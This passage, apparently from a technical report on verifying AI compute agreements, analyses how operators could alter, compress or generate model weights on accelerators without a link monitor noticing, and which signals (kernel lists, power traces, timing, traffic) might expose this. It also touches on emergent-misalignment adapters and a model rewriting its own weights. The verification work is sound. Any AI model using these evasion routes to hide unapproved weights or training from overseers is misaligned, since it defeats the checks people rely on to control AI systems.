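If 1 percent of the answers are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 0.1 percent are false, the same chance takes about 3,000 checks. Cankaya and colleagues point out that these numbers do not depend on how much traffic the data centre handles. They hold only if a check always exposes a false answer and there are false answers to find. If a prover lets the approved model answer every user and uses the hidden one only for secret work, the verifier has nothing to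 catch until the prover tries to send out the results.

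## Weights changed on the chip after loading

An operator who has loaded an approved model can turn it into a different one without loading another. The reasons are usually legitimate. Companies adapt models to their customers' needs, fix faults and train on new data, and a program on the accelerator may then overwrite weights that arrived hours earlier. The hash taken at loading stays the same. Depending on the method, the data that crosses the link to the chip afterwards ranges from a few dozen bytes to a complete second set of weights.

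### Adapters

The usual way to adapt a large model cheaply is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The developer leaves the model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them, known as an adapter. A model stores most of its weights in large tables, or matrices. For each matrix W that the developer wants to change, LoRA uses

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W, but B and A contain far fewer numbers. For a 4 × 4 matrix, B could be a column of four numbers and A a row of four, so eight numbers would be enough to change all sixteen weights. The width of B, here 1, is the adapter's rank.

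Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has the shape that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists for Meta's model of that size, with 80 layers that represent each token as 8,192 numbers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. An operator uses rank 16 and adapts two of the attention matrices, the query matrix (8,192 × 8,192) and the value matrix (8,192 × 1,024). The adapter then has

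16 × (8,192 + 8,192) + 16 × (8,192 + 1,024) = 409,600 numbers per layer,

or about 33 million over 80 layers. At 2 bytes each they take up 66 MB, less than 0.05 percent of the 140 GB that crossed the link at 09:00. A PCIe 5.0 link can carry them in about a millisecond.

The software can keep the adapter separate, so that the chip computes the outputs of W and BA and adds them. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of the method by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that one server can hold many adapters this way and use them for different customers at the same time. The approved weights stay unchanged in memory, even though the customers are getting answers from different models. Alternatively, the software can merge the adapter by replacing W with W + BA. In the example, 66 MB of new data would change 6 billion weights, which take up 12 GB. At the MI300X's peak memory speed, the merge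 would take only about 5 milliseconds.

A monitor that records everything on the link also records the adapter, but the adapter's 66 MB does not stand out beside the 216 MB of code and commands that Petrie and Aarne estimate for six hours. If the parties require a manifest that accounts for every byte, the prover has to declare the adapter. The approving body could then test the adapted model and list the adapter's fingerprint next to the model's.

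### How much a small adapter can change

The adapter in the worked example is fairly weak. Thinking Machines found that adapters on the attention matrices alone do clearly worse than adapters on the MLP matrices, even with the same number of trained weights. Adapting all seven large matrices in each layer at rank 16 would take about 207 million weights, or 414 MB, still only 0.3 percent of the model.

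Thinking Machines compared full fine-tuning, which trains every weight, with LoRA using adapters on all the matrices. In supervised training, where the model is trained to imitate written examples, LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized data sets but fell behind when there was more data than the adapter could absorb. In reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that score well, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at rank 1. An adapter is therefore a poor way to teach a model a large body of new material, but it can change how the model uses its existing knowledge.

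Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to a model's weights can be. Their method breaks each weight matrix into its main components and combines these using fixed random tables, so that only a few numbers need training. Training 13 numbers raised a 7.6-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, from 76 to 91 percent. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, less than the 32-byte hash that a monitor would make of them. The chip also needs the random tables, but a program can generate them when needed. Across six maths tests, the 13 numbers raised the model's average from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, which reached 55.2 percent.

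These results depend heavily on the training method and the model. Supervised training with 13 numbers reached only 83 percent on GSM8K, and Llama models needed about 500 numbers to reach 85 percent. The researchers tested only maths, and suggest that the model may already have had the necessary knowledge and learned only a new style, such as writing longer solutions. Changing a few bytes probably could not add a skill that the model lacks completely. This is only partly reassuring for a verifier, because an approving body may have listed the model on the condition that it does not use some of the skills it already has.

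A more worrying example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), which tested adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on a model with 32 billion parameters, the broad misbehaviour was most common at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as the rank increased. The effect did not appear in smaller models, so it may not be general, but it shows that a verifier can't assume a small adapter is harmless. Such training is also quick. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), each run that produced a misaligned adapter took 20 to 75 minutes on a single H100- or H200-class GPU.

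### Merging and editing

Developers also merge models, for example by averaging their weights. To merge two full models on the chip, the host has to send the second one, which is another 140 GB in the example. It has to send them in portions because only 52 GB of device memory is free, and a monitor would record all of it. Merging adapters adds much less traffic. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, illustrates how developers can mix two adapters to combine the concepts that each one learned. Developers can also make one change on top of another. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* describes merging a misaligned adapter into its base model and then training a fresh adapter on top to correct the behaviour. Someone who knows only the base model's fingerprint can't tell how many such steps have followed.

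Direct editing changes chosen weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and the ability to run tests on itself. The researchers blocked all training, so the model had to work out each edit by reasoning. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new maths problems by 6.6 points, and fewer of its answers ran into the length limit. The model could not do this reliably, and it withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions that had a final check on reserved problems. Smaller models in the same family made no edit or broke themselves.

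One of the tools available to the model computed

W − αuuᵀW,

where u is a direction in the list of numbers that the model uses to represent a token. The formula weakens whatever the matrix contributes in that direction by a fraction α. In the experiment, a program on the CPU wrote the edits, and new matrices would then have to cross the link, where a monitor could record them. But the edit itself contains very little information. For the 70-billion-parameter model, u has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 KB, and an accelerator can do the rest of the arithmetic.

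Fan and colleagues also found that the model could solve almost nothing after they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, typically 200 times as large as the matrix's normal weights. In the 70-billion-parameter model, eight rows of an MLP's output matrix hold about 229,000 weights, or 0.0003 percent of the total, so spot checks would probably miss the change.

### One step of training

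Training can change every weight without any weights crossing the link. To fine-tune a model that is already in device memory, the host sends a batch of text. The chip then does the following:

1. It runs the model on the text and has it predict each next token.
2. It measures how wrong the predictions were. This measure is the loss.
3. It works backwards through the layers to find how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. These values are the gradients.
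4. It moves each weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, and writes the new value over the old one.

A model with one weight shows the arithmetic. Let the weight w be 0.5, the input 2 and the correct output 3. The model multiplies w by the input and predicts 1. If the loss is the square of the error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4, and the gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. With a step size of 0.05, the new weight is

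0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.

The model now predicts 1.8, and the loss falls to 1.44. The chip received the numbers 2 and 3 and the instructions for the calculation, but not the new weight, 0.9, which it computed itself.

A large model can also be retrained with relatively little data. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which supervised training on a thousand worked examples was enough to teach a model to reason. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens of 4 bytes each, the whole set would be 40 MB. A model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights, so the examples recorded by the monitor would be 0.25% of the size of the weights they could change. In the monitor's record, the examples would look much like users' prompts, apart from the code sent with them.

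### Memory limits

Training needs much more memory than answering questions, which restricts what a prover can do on one chip. Most developers train with Adam, a method that adjusts the step for each weight using running averages of its recent gradients and of their squares. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting large models into memory, gives the usual count, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it:

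2 bytes (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (more precise copy of the weight) + 8 (two averages) = 16 bytes per parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.1 TB. Six MI300X chips would have just enough memory for this, with almost none left for the intermediate results that the backward pass also needs. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 128 GB, which would nearly fill the 141 GB of an NVIDIA H200. The intermediate results can be large. *ZeRO* gives the example of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose weights take up only 3 GB but which developers could not train with standard software on a 32 GB GPU.

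A prover could not train the 70-billion-parameter model by standard methods on the one chip that serves it, because that chip has too little memory. But a server with eight MI300X chips has 1.5 TB of memory, and its chips can exchange gradients over direct links that bypass the monitor.

Newer methods need less memory. Storing the running averages less precisely saves several bytes per parameter, and *M+Adam* (2026) reports that its own version uses 9 or 10 bytes per parameter. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ChunkFT*, reduce memory further by training only part of the model at a time. They fine-tuned all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model on a single 24 GB graphics card, and those of a 70-billion-parameter model on two 80 GB chips, which together have less memory than one MI300X. Training an adapter requires gradients and averages only for the adapter's own parameters, so the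 33 million in the example would add about 0.5 GB to the 140 GB of fixed weights.

| Method | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Adam | 128 GB | 1,120 GB |
| Adam with less precise records | 72 to 80 GB | 630 to 700 GB |
| Training part of the model at a time | Fits in 24 GB | Fits in 160 GB |
| Rank-16 adapter on query and value matrices | 16.1 GB | 140.5 GB |

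The third row includes everything the chip needs, while the others leave out intermediate results.

Some low-memory methods are easy to notice because they keep most of the data in host memory. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains models with up to 120 billion parameters on one H200 by sending each layer's weights to the GPU when needed and sending the gradients back. At 2 bytes per value, the largest model requires at least 240 GB of traffic in each direction for every step. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (Yang and Wen, 2026) reports fine-tuning a model of 123 billion parameters on a consumer graphics card, with the CPU updating the weights. Here too, the new weights have to cross the link before the GPU can use them, so a monitor could fingerprint every version. A prover who wants to train without this traffic has to fit everything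 into device memory. For a large model, the likely options are currently adapters or methods like *ChunkFT*.

### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning needs even less incoming data, because the model writes its own training text. It makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Thinking Machines estimate that each attempt gives the model about one bit of information, roughly whether it succeeded. One of their experiments used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, which gives 320,000 bits, or 40 KB. At the same rate, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero supplied about 660 KB. The problems must also reach the chip, and the answers often leave it for scoring. But prompts and answers cross the link in ordinary use too, so the scores may be the only additional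 data.

Some training methods do not need outside scores. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, describes an earlier system that has a model answer a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. With such a method, the code could be the only thing sent over the link that distinguishes training from serving.

This kind of training is also becoming a way to use a model. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with 120 billion parameters on one research problem at a time. In each of 50 steps, the model produced 512 solutions and the system updated a rank-32 adapter. The method set new records on several tasks, including a mathematical bound and a GPU program that ran about twice as fast as the best human entry. A run cost around $500. The operator wants only the best solution and can throw the changed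 weights away. Each step changes the weights, so a verifier who later wanted to identify the model that found the solution would have to know which step produced it.

### Models that learn while they read

Test-time training updates a model's weights during use, and some recent designs do this for every long prompt. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that trains on the text it is reading, in batches of about 1,000 tokens. The updates store information about the text in the weights, so the model doesn't have to look back at every earlier token. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens on an H100, it was 2.7 times as fast as a standard design. Only the MLPs in the last quarter of the layers change. In a model shaped like Llama 3 70B, those MLPs would hold about 14 billion weights, a fifth of the total.

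Tandon and colleagues trained their models for this purpose from the beginning. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, added the ability to an existing model with 4 billion parameters through a relatively cheap round of further training. Their method rewrites the last matrix of an MLP after each chunk of text:

W_new = W_old + ηV̂ᵀZ.

Z contains the values the MLP computed for the tokens in the chunk, V̂ contains targets based on the tokens that come next, and η sets the step size. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best. A prompt of 131,072 tokens takes up about half a megabyte on the link and would cause 128 updates with 1,024-token chunks.

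Changes to the weights after loading can be temporary or lasting. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) separates a model's "fast" weights, which are specific to one piece of text, from its "slow" weights, which stay fixed during use. An operator can restore the fast weights to their original values before the next conversation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey that found 87 papers on updating models during use, describes a method that makes lasting changes by using a regular "sleep" phase to move the model's recent experience into its long-term weights.

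If an approving body accepts a model that updates its weights as it processes text, the weights will match the reference list only until processing starts, so a later mismatch in memory would not by itself show that the chip is running an unapproved model. The list would need to cover both the starting weights and the update program, and the verifier would need the user's text to compute what the weights should be at any later time.

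### What could give a change away

The code sent to the chip is the best evidence on the link that weights have been changed. A server that only answers users doesn't need the kernels that perform Adam updates. If the monitor has recorded all code since the chip's memory was empty, and the parties have agreed on a list of permitted kernels, the verifier can object to an unlisted kernel without understanding it. But training, like serving, consists mainly of matrix multiplication, and merging an adapter takes only multiplication and addition. Unlike serving, training and merging write their results to the part of memory that holds the weights. Commands normally include memory addresses, so a monitor that can interpret commands might detect these writes. The permitted kernels would also have to be simple enough for the verifier to know where they can write. This evidence is of little use for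 a model that learns while it reads, because its approved program constantly rewrites weights.

Outgoing traffic is reliable evidence only of large changes that the operator saves off the chip. Saving a fully retrained 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB of traffic, as much as 64 million tokens of answers at Cankaya's generous allowance of 250 bytes per token. A 66 MB adapter takes only as much as 264,000 tokens, and the 26 bytes from Morris and colleagues' experiment fit within the allowance for a single token. An operator who uses the changed model on the same chip doesn't need to copy anything off it. Training that spans several machines is easier to notice. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured an average of about 1 GB per second between two machines during training, compared with 10 KB per second while the machines answered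 requests. They warn that their method misses small training runs inside one cluster and may not work for adapters or reinforcement learning.

Power use can reveal training without access to the chip's data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a current probe on an H200's power supply to make 930 five-second recordings. A classifier distinguished training, serving and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including for models it had not encountered before. Adam-style weight updates were especially easy to recognise. The researchers then disguised training as serving in four ways and tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It caught at least 99 percent of the disguised training in three of the four cases.

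Those are good results for one GPU in a laboratory, but 97 percent is not enough for a single recording to count as proof. If the classifier were wrong about 3 percent of honest recordings, six hours of serving would produce

21,600 seconds ÷ 5 seconds × 0.03 ≈ 130 false alarms.

A verifier would have to look for long runs of positive results, which is reasonable for training that lasts 20 minutes or more, but short bursts are harder to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a set of recordings made for this problem, with episodes of training hidden inside declared serving. Merging an adapter in 5 milliseconds would take up a thousandth of one five-second recording. Fan and colleagues' method would also be difficult to recognise because, like serving, it only runs the model forwards, with no gradients or optimizer.

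The GPU's own performance readings are easier to collect. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) trained a classifier on more than 100 hours of these readings from 93 training programs (59 of them disguised as something else), 40 serving programs and 19 others. However, the prover controls the machine that produces the readings, and *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* warns that an operator can fake or replay them. They therefore suit a cloud company checking its customers, but not a government checking a rival.

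Timing is harder to fake in one respect, because a chip can't finish a task faster than its hardware allows. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores measurements that a verifier could use even if it trusts neither the host nor the GPU. Test tasks take longer when other work competes for the processor or fills the memory, so delays show that the chip is busy, but not what it is doing. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as reading it, so a chip that trains has less time for users, but so does a chip with a long queue of difficult prompts. The paper presents these measurements as a supplement to other checks, and they could not establish on their own whether the weights had changed.

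### Memory errors

Weights can also change by accident, when a stray particle or a failing memory cell flips a bit. The effect depends on which bit flips. In the common 16-bit format FP16, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.01 changes it by less than 0.1 percent, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent multiplies it by 65,536, to about 655. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that induced bit flips can alter weights in some GPUs' memory. One flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80 percent to 0.1 percent.

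The risk is smaller on the chips that matter most for an AI agreement. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, which uses HBM, and error-correcting memory can repair all the single-bit flips they observed elsewhere. Some errors will still go uncorrected in a large data centre. These errors can't be seen on the link, but the parties could usually distinguish them from training if they later hashed the weights in device memory chunk by chunk. A flipped bit changes one of the model's 33,400 chunks, whereas full fine-tuning changes nearly all of them.

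## Compressed weights and parameters generated on the chip

An operator can load a model without sending its weights in the form the chip will use. The host may send a compressed file that the chip unpacks, or a short number from which the chip generates billions of weights. In both cases the monitor accurately records what crosses the link, but the hash is of the file or the number, not of the weights the chip runs.

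### Lossless compression

Most developers release weights in BFloat16, a 16-bit number format. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the number's rough size, and seven hold the mantissa, which gives the remaining digits. For example, 0.15625 is 2⁻³ × 1.25, so the exponent stores the −3 and the mantissa stores the .25.

Weights tend to be small numbers of similar size, so the same few exponents recur. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents occur in language models' weights. According to *ZipServ* (2026), the seven most common exponents cover more than 95 percent of the weights. The signs and mantissas are close to random, so compressing them saves little.

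DFloat11, the format that Zhang and colleagues designed, leaves the signs and mantissas alone and gives common exponents shorter codes. Suppose half of a model's weights have exponent A, a quarter have B, and an eighth each have C and D. Codes of equal length would take 2 bits. With the codes 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits.

No code is the beginning of another, so a decoder can find where each one ends. In real models the exponents carry about 2.6 bits of information each, so compressing them shrinks a weight from 16 bits to about 11. DFloat11 shrank Llama-3.3-70B from 141.11 GB to 96.14 GB. At the typical saving of 30 percent, sending the 140 GB model from the earlier examples over the link would take 98 GB of traffic.

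The compressed file then stays in device memory. Whenever the chip reaches a layer, a kernel restores that layer's weights, and the program discards them after the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues compared the restored weights with the originals and found every bit identical, so the model's answers don't change.

*Approaching Shannon Bound with Lossless LLM Weight Compression* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) decodes even smaller pieces. Its kernel unpacks each tile of a matrix into the fast memory inside the processor just as the multiplication needs it, and never writes the unpacked tile to device memory. The space saved let a 176-billion-parameter model serve up to 95 requests at a time instead of 20, and raised throughput by as much as 60 percent. Operators therefore have good commercial reasons to compress their models, so a verifier can't treat compression as suspicious.

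### Quantised weights

Quantisation saves more space by rounding the weights. A common method stores each weight as a 4-bit whole number from −8 to 7 and gives every group of weights a shared scale factor. With a scale of 0.05, the weights 0.30, −0.11, 0.07 and 0.21 become 6, −2, 1 and 4. During computation the chip multiplies these by the scale and gets 0.30, −0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. At 4 bits per weight the 140 GB model takes 35 GB, plus about 2 GB for the scale factors if each group has 128 weights.

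Nobody can recover the original weights from the rounded ones, so a quantised model is different from the one the approving body tested. The difference may be small, and many benchmark studies treat 8-bit quantisation as safe. But Zhang and colleagues cite a test in which it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on reasoning tasks from 48.8 to 44.3 percent. An approving body would probably want to test each quantised version and list it separately. It could at least confirm where a version came from, because anyone with the 16-bit weights, the settings and any sample data the method uses can repeat the rounding and compare hashes.

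Quantisation also gives a prover more room to hide a second model. At 4 bits each, about 100 billion parameters fit into the 52 GB left free on an MI300X, instead of 26 billion at 16 bits. A hidden model of 26 billion parameters would need only about 13 GB of traffic, which a PCIe 5.0 link can carry in 0.2 seconds.

### Why compressed data defeats a simple match

An honest operator who loads an approved model in DFloat11 will fail the check, because the hash of the compressed weights won't match the one on the reference list. Adding the hash of one compressed version may not be enough. A compression format usually specifies how to decompress a file but not how to compress it, so two versions of the same tool can compress the same model into different files.

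The opposite problem is that an unfamiliar stream could contain anything. Good compression removes the regularities that would show what the data is, so the result looks much like noise, as encrypted data does. A prover could encrypt a forbidden model, send it over the link, and include the 32-byte key in the kernel that unpacks it. A monitor that hashed the stream would have an accurate record of the 98 GB sent but couldn't tell what the data was.

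Some accelerators now decompress data in hardware. NVIDIA's *Decompression Engine* describes a circuit in the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300 that decompresses the general-purpose formats Snappy, LZ4, Deflate and GZip at up to 600 GB per second. The circuit works with the copy engine, so the host can send compressed data over PCIe and the chip decompresses it on the way into memory.

Because these formats are public, a monitor could unpack the stream too and hash the result, but it would need faster hardware. If the data compresses to 70 percent of its original size, a link carrying 64 GB per second delivers 91 GB of unpacked weights per second, and the monitor would need 22 of the hashing circuits in Cankaya's estimate instead of 16. A prover could also overload the monitor with very repetitive data, which Deflate can shrink about a thousandfold. It seems simpler to hash the compressed stream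 and unpack it later in the auditing room.

### Approving a file together with its decoder

The reference list could instead pair the fingerprint of each compressed file with the fingerprint of the decoder that unpacks it. The approving body would run the decoder once and confirm that the output is the approved model. If the decoder is deterministic, loading the same file with it later must produce the same weights.

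The decoder has to include its tables, because they determine what every code means. DFloat11's take up only 1,280 bytes. *ZipServ* reports that the three most common exponents account for more than 67 percent of weights, so the top two must account for at least 44 percent. Swapping the codes for those two in the tables would change all of those weights without changing the compressed file or its fingerprint. The altered model would probably produce nonsense, but the example shows why the file's fingerprint alone can't identify the model.

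Approving pairs makes the code on the link as important as the weights, and monitoring code is harder in several ways:

- The host sends kernels in compiled form. The same decoder compiles to different bytes for different chips and compiler versions, so it needs an entry for each.
- The verifier must know from the commands that the decoder read the approved file and not some other part of memory.
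- A decoder like DFloat11's runs again for every layer each time the model processes a batch of tokens. Checking it at loading time is not enough, because the host could send a different one an hour later.
- Tan and colleagues combine decoding and multiplication in one kernel, so the approving body would have to examine a large part of the serving program.

NVIDIA's hardware engine avoids some of this work because its decoder is never sent over the link, but the verifier then has to trust that the chip follows the published format. The record may also vary between loads, because NVIDIA's software library uses the engine by default but switches to an ordinary kernel if the memory does not meet the engine's requirements.

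The parties could reduce the burden by permitting only a few public decoders and requiring the operator to state in the manifest which one it used. They should also limit the decoders' size, because a decoder with a gigabyte of constants could contain its own model and output that instead of decoding the file.

### Parameters from a seed

A pseudo-random generator is a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. From the seed 1 it produces 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on, and anyone who starts with 1 gets the same sequence. This one repeats after 16 numbers, but a good generator with a seed of a few bytes can fill an accelerator's memory without repeating. *AdaMeZO* (2026), a paper on training with such numbers, reports a rate of 77.5 billion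 random values per second. At that rate, a chip that has received only a few bytes could take about a second to generate as many parameters as the 140 GB model has.

Those parameters would be useless by themselves, because a model with random weights produces gibberish. The generated numbers have to resemble trained weights to be useful.

Shafipour, Harrison and colleagues (2024), in *SeedLM*, tried to approximate a trained model this way. They divided the weights into blocks of eight. For each block, a program tried all 65,535 seeds of a 16-bit generator. Every seed produces three columns of random numbers, and the program looked for the seed whose columns, multiplied by three coefficients and added together, came closest to the real weights. The stored block consists of

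16 bits (seed) + 3 × 4 bits (coefficients) + 4 bits (shared exponent) = 32 bits,

or 4 bits per weight. On Llama 3 70B the method kept about 98 percent of the original accuracy on a set of standard tests. But a 4-bit seed-based file is no smaller than an ordinary 4-bit quantised one. The method's advantage was better accuracy at the same size, and it needed no sample data.

Later work has reduced the size only slightly. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (Ren, Paria and colleagues, 2026) describes Seed-Q, a system that gives more bits to the blocks that affect the model's output most. Seed-Q matched 4-bit SeedLM with 3.75 to 3.88 bits per weight on four models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. However, the researchers had to rebuild SeedLM themselves, and their version did somewhat worse than the published one. Seed-Q's blocks vary in length, and the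 file has no markers showing where each one ends. The decoder works out the lengths from other stored values, so someone who has the file but not the decoder can't even divide it into blocks.

| Encoding | Bits per weight | Size of a 70-billion-parameter model | Restores the exact 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFloat16 | 16 | 140 GB | Already exact |
| DFloat11 | About 11 | 98 GB | Yes |
| 4-bit quantisation with scale factors | 4.25 | 37 GB | No |
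| SeedLM, 4-bit | 4 | 35 GB | No |
| Seed-Q, at the rate for Llama-2-7B | 3.77 | 33 GB | No |
| SeedLM, 3-bit | 3 | 26 GB | No |

Much shorter descriptions are possible if the developer trains the network for them from the start. In *Kilobyte Models*, Dhayalkar (2026) generated a network's weights from a seed and a short list of adjustable numbers, and trained only the list. A handwritten-digit recognition network with 105,866 parameters fitted into 2 KB and classified 98.6 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 99.0 percent for the same network trained normally. On a harder set of clothing images, the gap grew to about two percentage points. Dhayalkar did not test language models, and digit recognition is an easy task, so the result is weak evidence about whether a large model could be equally compact.

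If a seed arrives over the link, the monitor records it, and an auditor can use it to regenerate the parameters. A kernel could instead take its seed from the chip's clock, which the monitor does not record. The parties would have to forbid this or require the program to report the seed.

### Updates stored as seeds

Seeds work better for describing a change to a model that is already on the chip. MeZO, a training method from *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), needs no gradients. At each step the chip does the following:

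1. It uses a seed to generate a random direction z, with one number for every weight.
2. It moves all the weights slightly in that direction and measures the loss.
3. It moves them equally far in the opposite direction and measures the loss again.
4. It restores the weights, then moves them along z by an amount that depends on the difference g between the two losses.

After T steps the weights are

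w_T = w₀ − η(g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + … + g_T z_T),

where w₀ are the starting weights and η is the step size. Since the seed reproduces every z, a complete record of the training consists of one seed and a list of the values of g. For a 66-billion-parameter model and 20,000 steps, that comes to

20,000 × 2 bytes = 40 KB.

A typical adapter for the same model takes up 38 MB. A prover could fine-tune the model elsewhere, then send 40 KB to an accelerator that holds the approved version and have the accelerator repeat the updates, which could change all 132 GB of weights.

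The transfer is small, but the chip has to do considerable work. At the rate in *AdaMeZO*, generating 66 billion numbers 20,000 times takes nearly five hours. Reproducing the weights exactly could take four times as long. *ZOCheck* (2026), a paper on recovering such training runs after a crash, explains that moving the weights back and forth leaves small rounding errors, so a replay has to repeat every movement in the original order. Otherwise the differences accumulate and can eventually change the course of training. A prover may not care about tiny differences, but an auditor who wants to match a fingerprint must follow the same order.

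This method is not yet a practical way to build a large model from nothing. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding*, show that the error of each estimated step, relative to the true gradient, is about

(number of parameters − 1) ÷ (number of random directions tried).

The paper's main comparison used models with 8.44 million parameters, and its own design tried 64 directions per step. For the same relative error, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 530,000 directions per step, each requiring two runs of the model. Splitting the model into smaller networks that train separately reduced the error at the 8.44-million-parameter scale.

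The record of such training would not be especially short either. Their version with two networks made 30,000 updates to each in one comparison. Storing a 2-byte value for every direction would take

2 × 30,000 × 64 × 2 bytes = 7.7 MB,

nearly half the size of the finished model at 2 bytes per weight. Fine-tuning needs so much less because most of what the final model can do is already in the starting weights.

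### Networks that write weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network whose output is another network's weights. *Text-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2025) presents one that takes a short description of a task, such as solving maths word problems, and generates an adapter for it in a single pass. The largest version has 55 million parameters, according to The Decoder's *new method adapts language models without training*, so at two bytes each, about 110 MB would cross the link. After that, the chip could generate each new adapter from only a few sentences of text.

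*LoRA Adapters On Tap*, a summary of the experiments, reports that the generated adapters raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on ten tests from 55.8 to 67.7 percent. Adding the description to the prompt without any adapter gave 60.6 percent, so some of the gain came from the description itself. On eight of the tests, adapters trained in the usual way did slightly better, scoring 75.8 percent against 73.9 for the generated ones. *Text-to-LoRA*, Sakana AI's own account, reports that the same hypernetwork can also store hundreds of existing adapters in compressed form, with some loss of detail.

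More recent systems write a document's contents into the weights. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) used a 309-million-parameter hypernetwork to produce an adapter in less than a second. On a reading-comprehension test, the adapted model answered without access to the text and achieved 82.5 percent of the score the original model got when given the text.

*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan et al., 2026) extended the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. Given only a three-word instruction and the preceding tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9 percent of the tokens in unseen documents with the generated adapter and 63.4 percent without it. The documents had up to 4,096 tokens, or 16 KB at 4 bytes per token. A text of that size would look like an ordinary prompt in a monitor's records, and the hypernetwork begins by running the text through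 the unmodified model, as a server would.

Hypernetworks that generate a complete model are still limited to small ones. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) generated all the weights of image classifiers such as ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, and these performed as well as the trained networks it learned from.

A hypernetwork is harder to approve than a decoder, which is listed with one file and produces one known model from it. A hypernetwork accepts any text and may produce a different adapter for each, so the approving body can test only a sample of the adapters. The body could restrict operators to approved texts, but that would remove most of the reason for using a hypernetwork.

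### How much a short description can specify

A simple count limits what any of these methods can do. A fixed program with n bits of input can produce at most 2ⁿ different outputs, because it has only 2ⁿ different inputs. A 32-byte seed can therefore select one of 2²⁵⁶ sets of weights. But there are

2^(140,000,000,000 × 8) ≈ 2^(1.12 × 10¹²)

possible 140 GB files, so almost none of them have a 32-byte seed.

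Searching for a seed that generates the exact weights does not compress them. To reproduce one particular 16-bit weight, a prover has to try about 65,536 seeds, and the seed that works takes about as many bits to store as the weight. Reproducing eight weights exactly takes around 2¹²⁸ attempts. SeedLM succeeds with 65,535 seeds per block only because it approximates the weights and adds coefficients to each seed.

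This is useful for a verifier who has a complete record of the traffic. If the 300 MB of other data in the earlier example had to describe an unrelated model with 26 billion parameters, they would provide

300,000,000 × 8 ÷ 26,000,000,000 ≈ 0.09 bits per parameter.

SeedLM already loses noticeable accuracy at 3 bits per parameter, more than thirty times as many as a hidden model of that size could use. No theorem rules out better compression, but a gap this large makes such a model very unlikely. A smaller hidden model is possible, since 300 MB can hold 600 million parameters at 4 bits each.

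### Why the limit gives little protection

The count applies to arbitrary weights, but trained weights result from a training program, a starting seed and some data, which together may take up much less space than the weights. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself, given only the rules, which fit on a page. Its developers needed computation on thousands of chips to produce the weights from such a short description.

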